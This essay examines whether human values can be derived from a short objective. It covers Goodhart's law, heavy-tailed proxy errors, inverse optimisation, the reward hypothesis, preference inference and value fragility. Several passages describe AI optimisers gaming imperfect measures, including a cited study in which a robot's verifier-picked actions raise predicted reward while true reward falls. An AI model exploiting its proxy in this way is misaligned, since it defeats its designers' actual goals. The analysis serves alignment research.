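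Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The machine could hold every attribute that U omits constant, in which case a suitably chosen U rises only when V does. Or people could keep replacing U, each time including the attributes they care about most in the current state. They prove that the second remedy increases V near each starting point if the machine wastes nothing. Both remedies repeatedly require information about V, so neither would help someone derive V from a fixed, simple U.

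### Picking the highest scorer

Even if U omits some things, a proponent might argue that a high U should still mean a high V because the two are correlated. How well this argument holds depends on the shape of the two distributions.

Suppose a machine chooses among a million options whose scores on U and V are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5. Scores are measured in standard deviations above the average. If the machine picks the option with the highest U, that option will score about 4.9 on U. For normal scores, an option's expected V is its U multiplied by the correlation, so its V should be about 2.4. This is much better than a random choice, but about 7,500 other options should have a higher V, and the chance that the machine has picked the option with the highest V is less than 1%.

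With a billion options, the machine's choice would score about 3 on V, and more than a million others would score higher. Searching more options improves the choice but also increases the number of options that are better than it.

Economists know this general problem as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes several ways this can happen. In the regressional form, the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so the option with the highest score is usually worse than its score suggests, as in the example with normal scores. In the extremal form, the search reaches options unlike any of those among which the correlation was observed, and the measure may relate to the goal completely differently for these options.

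The second form is much more dangerous, and heavy-tailed errors can produce it. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose U = V + error, where V is normal as before and the error is independent of V. The error lies between 1 and 1.6 three quarters of the time, but it exceeds any larger number e with probability 1/e³. The correlation between U and V is then about 0.76, considerably higher than in the previous example. The table shows the expected V of the option with the highest U.

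| Options searched | V with normal scores, correlation 0.5 | V with heavy-tailed errors, correlation 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.4 | 0.04 |

In a small search, the measure with the higher correlation gives the better result. In a large search, the option it ranks highest almost always has an extremely large error, and its V is about average. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected V eventually returns to its ordinary average as the required U rises. If the independent error has a light enough tail and V has no upper limit, the expected V rises without limit.

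When the error depends on the goal V, selecting for the measure can give a worse result than average. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* analyses a case in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and selecting for the measure drives the goal to its minimum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that with some power-law errors, the measure can even become negatively correlated with the goal. With normally distributed errors, the goal keeps rising as long as it varies more than the error, even though its correlation with the measure among the remaining high scorers shrinks towards zero. A correlation near zero among high scorers therefore does not by itself show that selection is harming the goal.

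U and V can agree almost perfectly and still have different optima. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) describe a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. People score the settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the one that causes a crash, 0. A machine that agreed exactly on the first three but scored the crash at 1 would crash the trains. They prove a similar result for worlds that vary continuously. However small the permitted disagreement, U can match V almost everywhere and still have a thin spike at the worst possible state. They stress that this proves only that such objectives exist, and that the one in their proof is not particularly natural.

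Experiments suggest that selecting actions by predicted reward often helps overall but does harm in particular cases. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot controller proposed several actions and an imperfect verifier picked the one with the highest predicted reward. Across 60 cases, increasing the number of proposals from 1 to 75 raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for a perfect verifier. But in one group of tasks about human safety, increasing the number from 30 to 75 lowered the rate from 82% to 70%. When the robot had to place a frying pan, the predicted reward of the chosen action rose from 0.12 to 0.20 while its true reward fell from slightly above zero to slightly below.

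The result also depends on the starting mixture of options. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) simulated a learner whose verifier wrongly accepted some bad answers. When the starting share of these answers was 10%, training made the learner more accurate. At 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that this rise and fall was common across a wide range of environments and pairs of objectives.

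Heavy tails are not always bad, because V can have one too. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that picking the top-scoring answer can keep improving the result if the correct answers have the dominant tail. Some measures also have light tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two models that score chatbot output and found that the scores looked mostly normally distributed. This makes heavy-tailed errors less likely, but their reassuring theorems also require the errors to be independent of V, which Kwa and colleagues doubt.

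Compression progress seems dangerous to maximise, because the encryption device scores far above any ordinary activity and has almost no value. Compression progress could correlate very closely with V across ordinary activities, but that correlation would not be evidence about the device. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that people need to test a measure under the same optimisation pressure that a maximiser will apply.

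### Whether there is a best option

A proponent could try to prove optimality by elimination instead of citing correlations. They would show that each way of life lacking art, science or people could be changed in some way that would teach the machine more. If every alternative can be improved, it seems to follow that the one remaining way of life is the optimum.

The mathematician Oskar Perron devised a parody of this argument, which MacTutor's *Oskar Perron* retells. Let N be the largest whole number. If N were greater than 1, then N² would be larger still, which is impossible. Therefore N = 1. The only error is the assumption that a largest whole number exists. Squaring gives a larger number for every candidate except 1, yet 1 is the smallest positive whole number.

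Perron was commenting on Jakob Steiner's attempts to prove that a circle encloses more area than any other shape with the same perimeter. The ancient Greeks knew this but had no complete proof. Siegel's *A Historical Review of the Isoperimetric Theorem in 2-D* explains that Steiner published the first of his five attempts in 1841. He showed how to increase the area of any shape that is not a circle without changing its perimeter. If the shape has a dent, flipping the dent outwards adds area. If it has no dent, the next step is to draw a line that divides the perimeter in half. If one side has more area, replacing the other side with a mirror image of the larger one increases the total. If the sides have equal area but the shape is not a circle, some point on the boundary forms an angle other than 90° with the two ends of the line. Bending the shape at that point, as if it had a hinge, until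 the angle is 90° increases the area of that half, and a mirror image of it completes the new shape.

Steiner had proved that no shape other than the circle could be the best. Karl Weierstrass pointed out that Steiner had not proved that a best shape exists, and later developed the methods to fill this gap. The circle is in fact the best shape, but Siegel gives an example where the same gap leads to a wrong answer. The problem is to find the point D, on a line above and parallel to a segment AB, that makes the angle ADB as small as possible. One rule improves every point on the line except the one directly above the middle of AB, but that point gives the largest angle. No point is the best, because the angle keeps shrinking as D moves further away.

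A learning machine could face the same situation. Suppose it can spend any number of days building a telescope, and a telescope that took n days to build will teach it n bits. Building for one more day improves every plan except the plan to build forever. By Steiner's reasoning, that plan must be the best one, even though it teaches the machine nothing.

An optimum is guaranteed to exist if the number of options is finite, or if U is continuous and the feasible set is compact, which for a list of numerical quantities means that the set is bounded and includes its own boundary. A proponent could reasonably argue that a machine with a limited lifetime and memory has finitely many policies. Elimination then becomes a valid method of proof, and an attractive one, because each rival needs only one improvement and nobody has to calculate the highest U. But the improvements have to cover every rival.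 A proponent who wants to show that art and science are optimal for compression progress must find an improvement on the encryption device that leads back towards art and science. Hardly any improvement is possible, because the device already gives the machine almost as many bits as its sensors can deliver.

### Flat places that are not peaks

Elimination usually involves large changes. Another common argument involves small ones, but the present amount of art is not necessarily the best just because slightly more or less makes no difference to U. A point where small changes have no first-order effect is called stationary. Every smooth peak inside the feasible set is stationary, but so are the bottom of a valley and a saddle point, where U rises in some directions and falls in others.

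The best-known example of this confusion is the principle of least action in physics. Physicists use it to derive a great deal from one quantity, so it is a tempting model for deriving human values from one objective. That quantity, the action, is a moving object's kinetic energy minus its potential energy, added up over time. Despite the principle's name, the object's path only has to make the action stationary, not minimal.

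A weight bouncing on a spring illustrates the difference. Hold the start and end of its motion fixed, with a time T between them, and add a small bulge ε sin(πt/T) to its path. If the weight has mass m and a full bounce takes 2π/ω, the action changes by

(ε²mT/4) × (π²/T² − ω²)

This is positive when T is less than half a bounce, so the bulge increases the action. When T is more than half a bounce, it is negative, and the true path no longer has the least action because adding the bulge lowers it. The true path doesn't have the most action either, because adding rapid wiggles always increases it. It is now a saddle point of the action, though the weight still obeys the same law.

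Testing many small changes one at a time may not even establish a local optimum. In 1899 Giuseppe Peano published an example that one can write as

U = (2x² − y)(y − x²)

Let x be a small change in the amount of art and y a small change in the amount of science. U is zero at the starting point, where x and y are both zero. Changing either amount alone lowers U, and so does changing both in any fixed proportion, as long as the changes are small enough. The starting point is therefore a local maximum along every straight line through it. But if art goes up by 0.1 and science by 0.015, U rises to 0.000025, and U is above zero everywhere on the curve y = 1.5x² near the starting point, except at the starting point itself. A proponent who tested only small enough changes in fixed proportions would miss this improvement.

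If a curious machine behaves well after training, that is weak evidence about the option with the highest U. Most training methods make small adjustments and stop when these no longer help, so the result may be only a stationary point or a local optimum.

### Several objectives at once

One could instead try to derive human values from a simple combination of a few quantities, such as learning and comfort. The best options for such a combination form the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible options where the machine can't get more of one quantity without giving up some of another.

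The obvious way to combine quantities is a weighted sum. With positive weights, its optimum is always on the frontier, but some points on the frontier are not the optimum of any weighted sum.

| Life | Learning | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but study | 10 | 0 |
| Nothing but rest | 0 | 10 |
| Some of each | 4 | 4 |

Study, rest and the mixed life are all on the frontier. If learning has weight w between 0 and 1 and comfort has weight 1 − w, the mixed life always scores 4, while study scores 10w and rest scores 10(1 − w). At least one of the scores for study and rest is always 5 or more, so no choice of weights selects the mixed life. Multiplying the two quantities instead would select it, since its product is 16 and the others' products are 0.

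If the mixed life scored 6 on each, any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. The problem arises because the frontier bends inwards at 4 and 4. It would disappear if a person could score 5 on each by studying for half their life and resting for the other half. That life would beat the mixed life on both scores and remove it from the frontier. In general, when every blend of two feasible options is also feasible, each point on the frontier is the optimum of some weighted sum, though some weights may have to be zero.

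Choosing at random between study and rest is a poor substitute for mixing them. The random policy averages 5 on each quantity, so a machine that maximises expected scores would choose it over the mixed life. But anyone living under it gets either no comfort or no learning, so if V is the product of the two, V is 0 every time.

More flexible formulas can reach the points that weighted sums miss. For any point on a bounded frontier, even a bad one, a construction in Cross and colleagues' proof gives a continuous objective that rises with every quantity and has its optimum at that point. In their example, a restaurant's managers train a machine to pursue two quantities, the number of meals it serves and how much customers enjoy them. The frontier includes a point where the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and nobody enjoys them, and some objective that rewards both more meals and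 more enjoyment has its optimum there. Naming the right quantities is not enough, because the optimum also depends on the rate at which the objective trades one for another. If a proponent finds a formula that increases with learning and comfort and has a good life as its optimum, this shows only that the good life, like the restaurant whose meals nobody enjoys, is at a point where neither quantity can be increased without reducing the other.

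## Finding an objective that makes a given outcome optimal

In inverse optimisation, mathematicians start from a choice or an outcome and look for an objective that makes it optimal. Such an objective exists even for a restaurant whose meals please no one. Proponents of a learning objective often do something similar, starting with a world they like and looking for a quantity that it maximises. Whether finding one means anything depends on which objectives they were willing to consider.

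### Objectives that fit anything

If any objective is allowed, we can always find one that makes a given outcome optimal. An objective that scores every option zero makes every option optimal, because they all tie. To avoid ties, an objective can give a point for each action the agent actually took and nothing for any other action. This makes even a mistake optimal, such as walking into a lamp post while reading a phone, because any other sequence of actions would score lower.

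This is a practical problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where engineers watch what an agent does and try to infer the reward it is pursuing. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards that make an observed policy optimal, and found a great many. For example, someone who could spend each evening at home or in the pub might always stay at home. If home is worth h and the pub is worth p, any values with h at least as large as p make that choice optimal. The person may love being at home, may dislike both places but the pub more, or may not care at all.

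Ng and Russell suggested picking a reward that separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives by the widest margin. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this gives h = 1 and p = −1, so a mild preference for staying in becomes the strongest possible liking for home and dislike of the pub. This is a sensible way to get a single answer, but the strength of the inferred preference comes from the rule, not from anything the person did.

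The same method works for human values. An objective could give one point to the exact history of a flourishing civilisation and zero to every other history. The civilisation would be its unique optimum, but whoever wrote the objective would have to describe the civilisation first.

### What a restriction rules out

Asking whether an objective makes a given outcome optimal becomes interesting when some objectives are ruled out. For example, Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that a constant utility function fits any set of purchases, so they require utility to rise when the shopper gets more of everything. Some sets of purchases then fit no allowed utility function.

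| | Bread | Wine | Basket bought | Spent | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £1 | £2 | 1 loaf, 4 bottles | £9 | £6 |
| Week 2 | £2 | £1 | 4 loaves, 1 bottle | £9 | £6 |

In week 1 this shopper could have bought week 2's basket and had £3 left to spend on more of both goods, so buying week 1's basket shows a strict preference for it. The week 2 purchase shows the opposite preference in the same way, and no single ranking can contain both. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a shopper's purchases contain no such cycle, of any length, then some continuous, increasing utility function with no increasing returns fits all of them.

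If the shopper had swapped the baskets, buying mostly bread when bread was cheap and mostly wine when wine was cheap, there would be no cycle. For b loaves and w bottles, one utility function that fits these choices is the smaller of b + 2w and 2b + w, which gives the two baskets equal utility. Adding 3 to the first expression gives another function that fits but ranks the bread-heavy basket higher, and adding 3 to the second instead gives one that ranks the wine-heavy basket higher. Passing Afriat's test therefore shows that the shopper could be maximising some utility function, but not which one.

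The engineer Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 which automatic controllers are optimal for something. Imagine a device that drifts away from its target at a rate equal to its distance x from it. A controller pushes back at g times x, so any g above 1 eventually returns the device to the target. Kalman allowed only quadratic costs, which for this device means adding up

q x² + push²

over time, where q is positive and says how much being off target matters compared with effort. The cheapest controller has g = 1 + √(1 + q), which is always more than 2. A controller with g = 3 is therefore optimal for q = 3, and for no other q. One with g = 1.5 works, but it is too timid to be optimal for any cost of this form. For systems with one control input, Kalman's general test is that the feedback must not make the system more sensitive to disturbances at any frequency.

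If the engineer also allows the cost (push + 1.5x)², the timid controller becomes optimal again, because its push is always −1.5x and its cost is therefore always zero. This is the same kind of objective as the lamp post's, since it measures only how far a push differs from the one the timid controller already makes.

Physicists ask the question about equations of motion: is there an action that the observed motion makes stationary? Nigam and Banerjee (2016), in *A Brief Review of Helmholtz Conditions*, prove the conditions for one to exist, which bear the name of Hermann von Helmholtz. For a single coordinate x, with the law of motion written as F = 0 and primes marking rates of change, the condition is

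∂F/∂x′ = d/dt (∂F/∂x″)

A weight on a spring with friction obeys F = mx″ + cx′ + kx = 0, where m is the mass, c the friction and k the spring's stiffness. The left side of the condition is c and the right side is the rate at which m changes, which is zero, so the condition fails whenever there is friction. Multiplying the whole equation by e^(ct/m) doesn't change the motion, but it makes the condition hold. The left side becomes c·e^(ct/m), which is also the rate at which the new coefficient of x″, m·e^(ct/m), changes.

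Udwadia and Cho observe in *Lagrangians for Damped Linear Multi-Degree-of-Freedom Systems* that the resulting formula for a damped oscillator, read literally, describes a weight whose mass and spring stiffness grow exponentially. If friction is light enough for the weight to keep swinging, the energy of this imaginary weight stays constant on average while the real one loses energy. They regard the formula as a mathematical convenience, not a description of the real system. The formula is also not unique. In *Ambiguities in the Association Between Symmetries and Conservation Laws*, Choudhuri, Ghosh and Talukdar give two for the same damped oscillator, one that contains time explicitly and one that does not.

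Once such multipliers are allowed, every system with a single coordinate passes the test, since Gaston Darboux proved in the nineteenth century that a suitable formula always exists. The test is more informative for systems with two coordinates. Udwadia and Cho find that two masses connected only by a damper appear to have no formula of the standard kind.

### Goals that no reward expresses

Computer scientists have long had this sort of argument about machines. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called a reward at each step and learns to make the total large. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of one such number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". It also depends on what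 information the reward can use. Researchers usually require a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's present situation and action, not on what came before.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks have no such reward. One is to cross a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Another has the same structure as the following case. A gardener plants roses or tulips in each of two beds, and the owner wants the beds to differ but doesn't mind which gets which. Each planting earns a fixed reward, and the two acceptable plans should tie for best, at 10 points, say:

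roses in the first bed + tulips in the second = 10

tulips in the first bed + roses in the second = 10

These four plantings earn 20 points in total. The same four plantings also make up the two plans the owner dislikes, roses in both beds and tulips in both, so those plans also total 20 points and at least one of them must score 10 or more. Variety is one of the things a learning objective is supposed to produce, yet no reward of the standard kind can represent this ordinary wish for it.

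The fix is to include what is already in the first bed in the gardener's situation, and to reward the gardener for planting something different in the second. This works, but it widens the family of objectives, and a reward that can depend on the entire past can express far more than one that depends only on the present.

Abel and colleagues also found an efficient way to decide whether a task has a Markov reward and to produce one if it does. When they tried it on random tasks in tiny worlds, typically with four situations and three actions, nearly every setting they tested included some tasks with no such reward. A task can also have a suitable reward in each of several worlds without any single reward suiting all of them. This may be the most relevant result for human values, because it suggests that an objective fitted to life as it is now may fail when circumstances change.

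Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, including gambles over histories, and use five axioms. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
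- Transitivity: preferences don't run in circles.
- Independence: mixing the same third possibility into two gambles doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four already guarantee a score u for every history. The hypothesis is then trivially true if the reward may depend on the whole past, because the agent can simply receive, at each step, the amount by which that step raised u. The fifth axiom is what makes a Markov reward possible. It requires that putting the same event t in front of two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for all histories. The score then obeys

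u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for t. The gardener's employer breaks this axiom. Putting roses in the first bed makes tulips better than roses in the second, and putting tulips there makes roses better. No factor between 0 and 1 can reverse a preference. A revised version of the paper links to a formalisation of this theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, so the remaining dispute is about whether real goals satisfy the axioms.

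The completeness requirement is a good reason to doubt the hypothesis. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that the hypothesis excludes goals whose parts are incomparable or have no common measure, and Frankena thought that human satisfactions were like that. Safety rules can also violate independence. Suppose a laboratory wants to learn as much as possible while keeping expected injuries to at most one a year. It ranks a project with 2 units of learning and one expected injury above a project with 10 units and two expected injuries, because the second breaks the rule. But if a coin toss decides whether the chosen project goes ahead or the laboratory does nothing, both gambles obey the rule, and the laboratory's ranking reverses because the dangerous project now offers 5 expected units against 1. Bowling and colleagues discuss similar cases and conclude that constraints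 don't always respect their notion of a goal. One could equally conclude that the notion is too narrow, although a safety rule that permits a dangerous project on a coin toss is itself flawed.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions for three further kinds of task: those with several objectives, those sensitive to risk, and those that concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. Freedom partly belongs to the last kind, since people value being able to leave a town even when they are happy to stay.

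David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made a bolder proposal in *Reward Is Enough* (2021), where they argued that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that only wants food still needs to see, remember and plan. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply by Peter Vamplew and colleagues, disputes the assumption that a single number is enough. Silver and colleagues had written that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and had treated methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues think that a general intelligence needs several separate rewards. The mixed life that no weighted sum of learning and comfort would select is the kind of case that supports their view, although a single reward that is not a weighted sum can still select it.

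The dispute over Silver and colleagues' claim hardly matters for deriving human values, because the claim is about abilities, which an agent needs to pursue almost any goal. A squirrel may have to be clever to get nuts, but nothing in their argument implies that it would also be kind.

### Mistakes or preferences

The agents discussed so far are good at getting what they want. People often aren't, so the earlier restrictions no longer settle which objective they have. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour, biases included. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. Someone who loses at chess every week, for example, may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose.

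The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity and show that this doesn't help. Any reward and planner that together produce a person's behaviour must contain enough information to specify that behaviour. Three absurd explanations contain hardly anything more:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces this behaviour regardless.
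- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and the planner picks whatever pays most at each moment.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and the planner picks whatever pays least.

These are therefore among the simplest explanations available. Worse, any reasonable account of what someone wants has a counterpart of nearly the same length in which they want the opposite and act against their own wants, since reversing both the reward and the planner adds only a few bits.

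Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the reasonable account is longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify which actions were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to correct for this. If it were only 100 bits longer than an absurd account, a prior that halves the probability with each extra bit would make the absurd one about 10³⁰ times as likely.

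Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their result depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the right answer has a very short name. They restrict the result to reasonable languages, in which reversing a sign or picking the largest of several numbers takes a short program, and this seems fair. The result is harder to reconcile with the fact that people constantly judge what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what counts as wanting and what counts as a mistake, and that nobody could learn these assumptions from behaviour alone.

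A defender of information gain can use the same looseness. Nearly nine in ten Germans surveyed by Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero said they would not want to know when they will die. The defender can reply that these people value the information and are making a mistake, which may be true of some of them. But if every refusal to learn counts as a planning error, no behaviour could show that people value something else, and the theory would fit a species that hated learning as well as it fits us.

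### Restating morality as maximisation

Philosophers have used a similar method on moral views. Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best outcome, but many people think some acts, such as breaking a promise, can be wrong even when they produce more good. To consequentialise such a view, philosophers rank outcomes so that the acts it permits always come out best.

The first step is to count the act as part of its outcome, so that breaking a promise itself makes the outcome worse. That isn't enough, because one broken promise would still rank as better than five, and most people who believe in keeping promises think I shouldn't break one even to stop five strangers from breaking theirs. The ranking of outcomes must therefore differ from person to person, so that in mine, one promise broken by me is worse than five broken by others. If I also shouldn't break a promise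 today to stop myself from breaking five next year, the ranking must depend on the date too.

James Dreier argued in 1993 that any plausible moral theory can be rewritten this way, and that the interesting division is between theories that give everyone the same ranking and theories that do not. Douglas Portmore thinks the rewriting is worth doing because it keeps the attractive idea that it can never be wrong to bring about the best available outcome, without giving up the ordinary belief in promises and rights. Campbell Brown objected in 2011 that a consequentialism able to absorb every theory would have no content. He proposed requiring that everyone share one ranking, that at least one act always be permissible, and that verdicts be consistent across choices. Several moral theories cannot be rewritten within these limits.

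Brown's limits make it possible for consequentialism to be false, just as the assumption that more is better makes it possible for a theory of shopping to be false. If consequentialism couldn't be false, it would tell us nothing. But even when a theory can be restated as consequentialist, whoever restates it gets the ranking of outcomes from the theory's own verdicts. It would be strange to say that someone keeps a promise because of where keeping it falls in the ranking, since it was put there because they would keep it.

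### How much a match is worth

Counting bits gives a rough measure of how impressive it is when an objective matches a good outcome. Suppose there are about a million possible outcomes, people want one of them, and each objective's optimum is a random outcome. An objective chosen beforehand has a one-in-a-million chance of matching the outcome people want. But about a million objectives can be written in twenty bits, so a proponent who looks through all of them has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that matches, even if none has anything to do with human values.

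Picking one outcome from a million takes about twenty bits, so a twenty-bit objective that picks the right one is as long as the answer. If a twenty-bit objective picked the right outcome from 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, luck would be very unlikely to explain it, even after a search through every objective of that length. Real objectives don't pick at random, so these figures are only a guide. But they show why deriving values from an objective is informative only if the objective is short and its proponent fixed it before inspecting the outcomes. A long objective can contain the answer, and a proponent who has already seen the outcomes can search many short objectives for one that gives the desired answer.

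A proponent of information gain has to keep more than the formula fixed. They must also decide whether the hypotheses cover hidden facts or only laws, whether later learning counts for less, which data matter, and what the machine can build. Ten such yes-or-no decisions produce 1,024 different objectives, all called information gain. If the proponent makes these decisions by checking which version leads to art and friendship, those checks contribute up to ten bits of information to the result. Weighting data by importance, as Looks suggested, could add thousands more bits.

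Nobody can choose an objective without knowing something about what people value, so the practical condition is to state the objective exactly and then apply it to cases that weren't used to choose it. Physicists accept the principle of stationary action because the same short formulas keep predicting motions that nobody used in writing them. Schmidhuber's compression progress can be tested the same way. It is short, and he published it before Yudkowsky described the encryption device, so the device counts as evidence against compression progress as a complete goal for a machine.

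## Whether a short objective can pick out complicated values

Yudkowsky, who proposed the encryption device, also argues that every short objective will fail, because it takes a lot of information to specify what people value. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), he observes that when people first hear about the problem of making a superintelligent machine safe, they often propose a simple design that they think will be enough. He believes the problem has a solution, but not a simple one, and recommends that the machine learn human values in detail.

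### Complex, incompressible and fragile

Arbital breaks the argument into three premises. One is that V is complex, meaning it contains many independent facts that no simple rule generates. Suppose a designer tries to explain worthwhile happiness to an AI. The AI suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. When the designer objects, the AI suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a perfect simulation. The designer explains that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a real relationship a good one. Each of the designer's answers adds something the AI could not have worked out from the earlier ones.

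The story illustrates the premise but is weak evidence for it, because the designer never looks for a general principle. A principle such as "people want contact with reality" would have ruled out both the wire and the simulation, though the AI could not have learned from it what makes a good friend.

Arbital contrasts values with knowledge, which has a simple core, a preference for hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence. Natural selection shaped human brains to answer questions such as which snakes are poisonous, and the same brains later worked out general relativity. If values have no such core, an AI that behaves well in three kinds of situation may behave badly in a fourth. Learning has a short definition, which helps to explain why it is such a popular candidate for the single objective, but that is no reason to expect friendship and justice to have short definitions too.

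Another premise is that human values, V, are incompressible. This combines two claims. The first is that no simple principle summarises what people value, and the second is that no simple instruction to an AI would happen to produce highly valuable outcomes. Only the second directly contradicts the view of someone who proposes the learning objective. They can accept that V has no short description and still hope that some short objective U has the same optimum.

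The remaining premise is that V is fragile, meaning that a slightly wrong specification loses most of the value. Arbital gives the example of an AI that has only 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte specification. If the missing bytes contain the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy the good life, the AI might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it.

### When one omission ruins everything

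Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* gives three examples of minds that have almost all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom finds the best experience it can and repeats it forever. A mind that cares about feelings, but not about what they refer to, feels as though it has made discoveries and helped friends without doing either. A mind that doesn't value conscious experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them.

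An information-gain maximiser avoids the first two failures, since it learns nothing from repetition and its objective rewards real discoveries. But the third example nearly describes it, because the formula for information gain doesn't require anyone to be conscious.

Some people doubt that a mind would need boredom as a separate value. In an online discussion of the longer version of Yudkowsky's 2011 paper, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, one commenter argued that any efficient optimiser behaves as if bored while most of its options are unexplored. Another asked whether this was like saying that an optimiser feels hunger whenever it needs to eat. An optimiser may well behave like a bored mind at first, but if it explores only to find the best option, it has no reason to continue once further search stops helping.

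How much V falls when one part is omitted depends on how the parts combine. Suppose V has eighteen parts, the number of entries in Frankena's list, and a machine divides 100 units of resources among them. If each part contributes the square root of its share and V is the sum, V can reach at most 42.4. A machine that omits one part and divides everything equally among the other seventeen reaches 41.2, a loss of less than 3%. If V is instead the product of the parts, omitting one makes V zero.

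Both patterns seem to occur in human values. A world without consciousness might contain nothing good, whereas a world where nobody cared about their reputation could still be a fine place to live. *Value is Fragile* allows for this, since Yudkowsky claims only that more than one possible omission would destroy everything of value. A short objective is still risky, because its proponent has to be sure that it covers every part of human values whose omission would do this.

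### Counting strings

Arbital defends incompressibility with a counting argument. A 1,000-byte string is 8,000 bits long, and shortening it to 990 bytes requires a program of at most 7,920 bits that outputs it. There are fewer than 2⁷⁹²¹ programs that short but 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ strings, so fewer than one string in 2⁷⁹, or about one in 600 billion trillion, can be shortened that much. Arbital says fewer than one in 1,024, which is true but far weaker than it could be. That is roughly the figure for saving ten bits rather than ten bytes.

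Human values were not drawn at random from all possible strings, so the argument is weaker than the corrected figure makes it look. Only a tiny share of all strings are compressible, but much of what people write down is, because the processes that produce it leave patterns. An ordinary compression program, for example, can usually shorten a 1,000-byte passage of English by several hundred bytes. Evolution, upbringing and culture produced human values, and may have left patterns in them too.

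No one knows how long the shortest description of V is. Arbital says that Frankena's list would not fit into one page of Python code. A page of 50 lines with 40 characters each holds 2,000 bytes, so the 1,000-byte specification can only be an illustration. The counting argument does put the burden of proof on the proponent, who needs some reason to think that one of the few short objectives matches V. But the argument doesn't rule out such a reason.

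### Where a complicated optimum gets its detail

A short objective can have a complicated optimum. Suppose a delivery firm wants the shortest route through 1,000 towns. That objective fits in a sentence, but writing down an arbitrary order of 1,000 towns takes about 8,500 bits. The detail in the best route comes from the map, which takes 40,000 bits if each town's position takes 40.

The general rule is

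K(optimum) ≤ K(U) + K(world) + c

where "world" means a description of the feasible options and what each would lead to, and c is a constant. To prove it, write a program with three parts: the shortest program for U, the shortest program for the world, and a fixed routine that scores every option and prints the best. If programs mark their own ends, the length of the whole is the right-hand side of the formula, with c as the length of the routine. The program prints the optimum, so the shortest program that prints the optimum can't be longer.

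Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* gives the example of a program that generates a biology, makes 10⁴⁴ simulated organisms compete over many generations, and prints the highest scorer. The winner may look far more intricate than anything in the program, but its Kolmogorov complexity is no higher than the program's.

The proof requires the search to finish, which it will if the number of options is finite. It also requires a single winner. If a million options tie, the program needs up to 20 more bits to specify a particular one. Finally, U has to be computable. Suppose the options are all the strings of a million bits and U is Kolmogorov complexity, K. Some of these strings have a K of at least a million, so the optimum does too, although "the first string with the highest K" is a short description. The rule doesn't apply here because no program can compute K for every string and so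 carry out the search. It does apply to any agent that uses a real compression program in place of K.

Searching for an optimum takes time but adds no information. If the 1,000 towns lay on a regular grid, a short program could draw the map, and the best route would also have a short description, even if a computer needed a thousand years to find it. An optimum can therefore look complicated because the search was long or because the world is detailed, but only the world's detail can raise the optimum's K far above the objective's.

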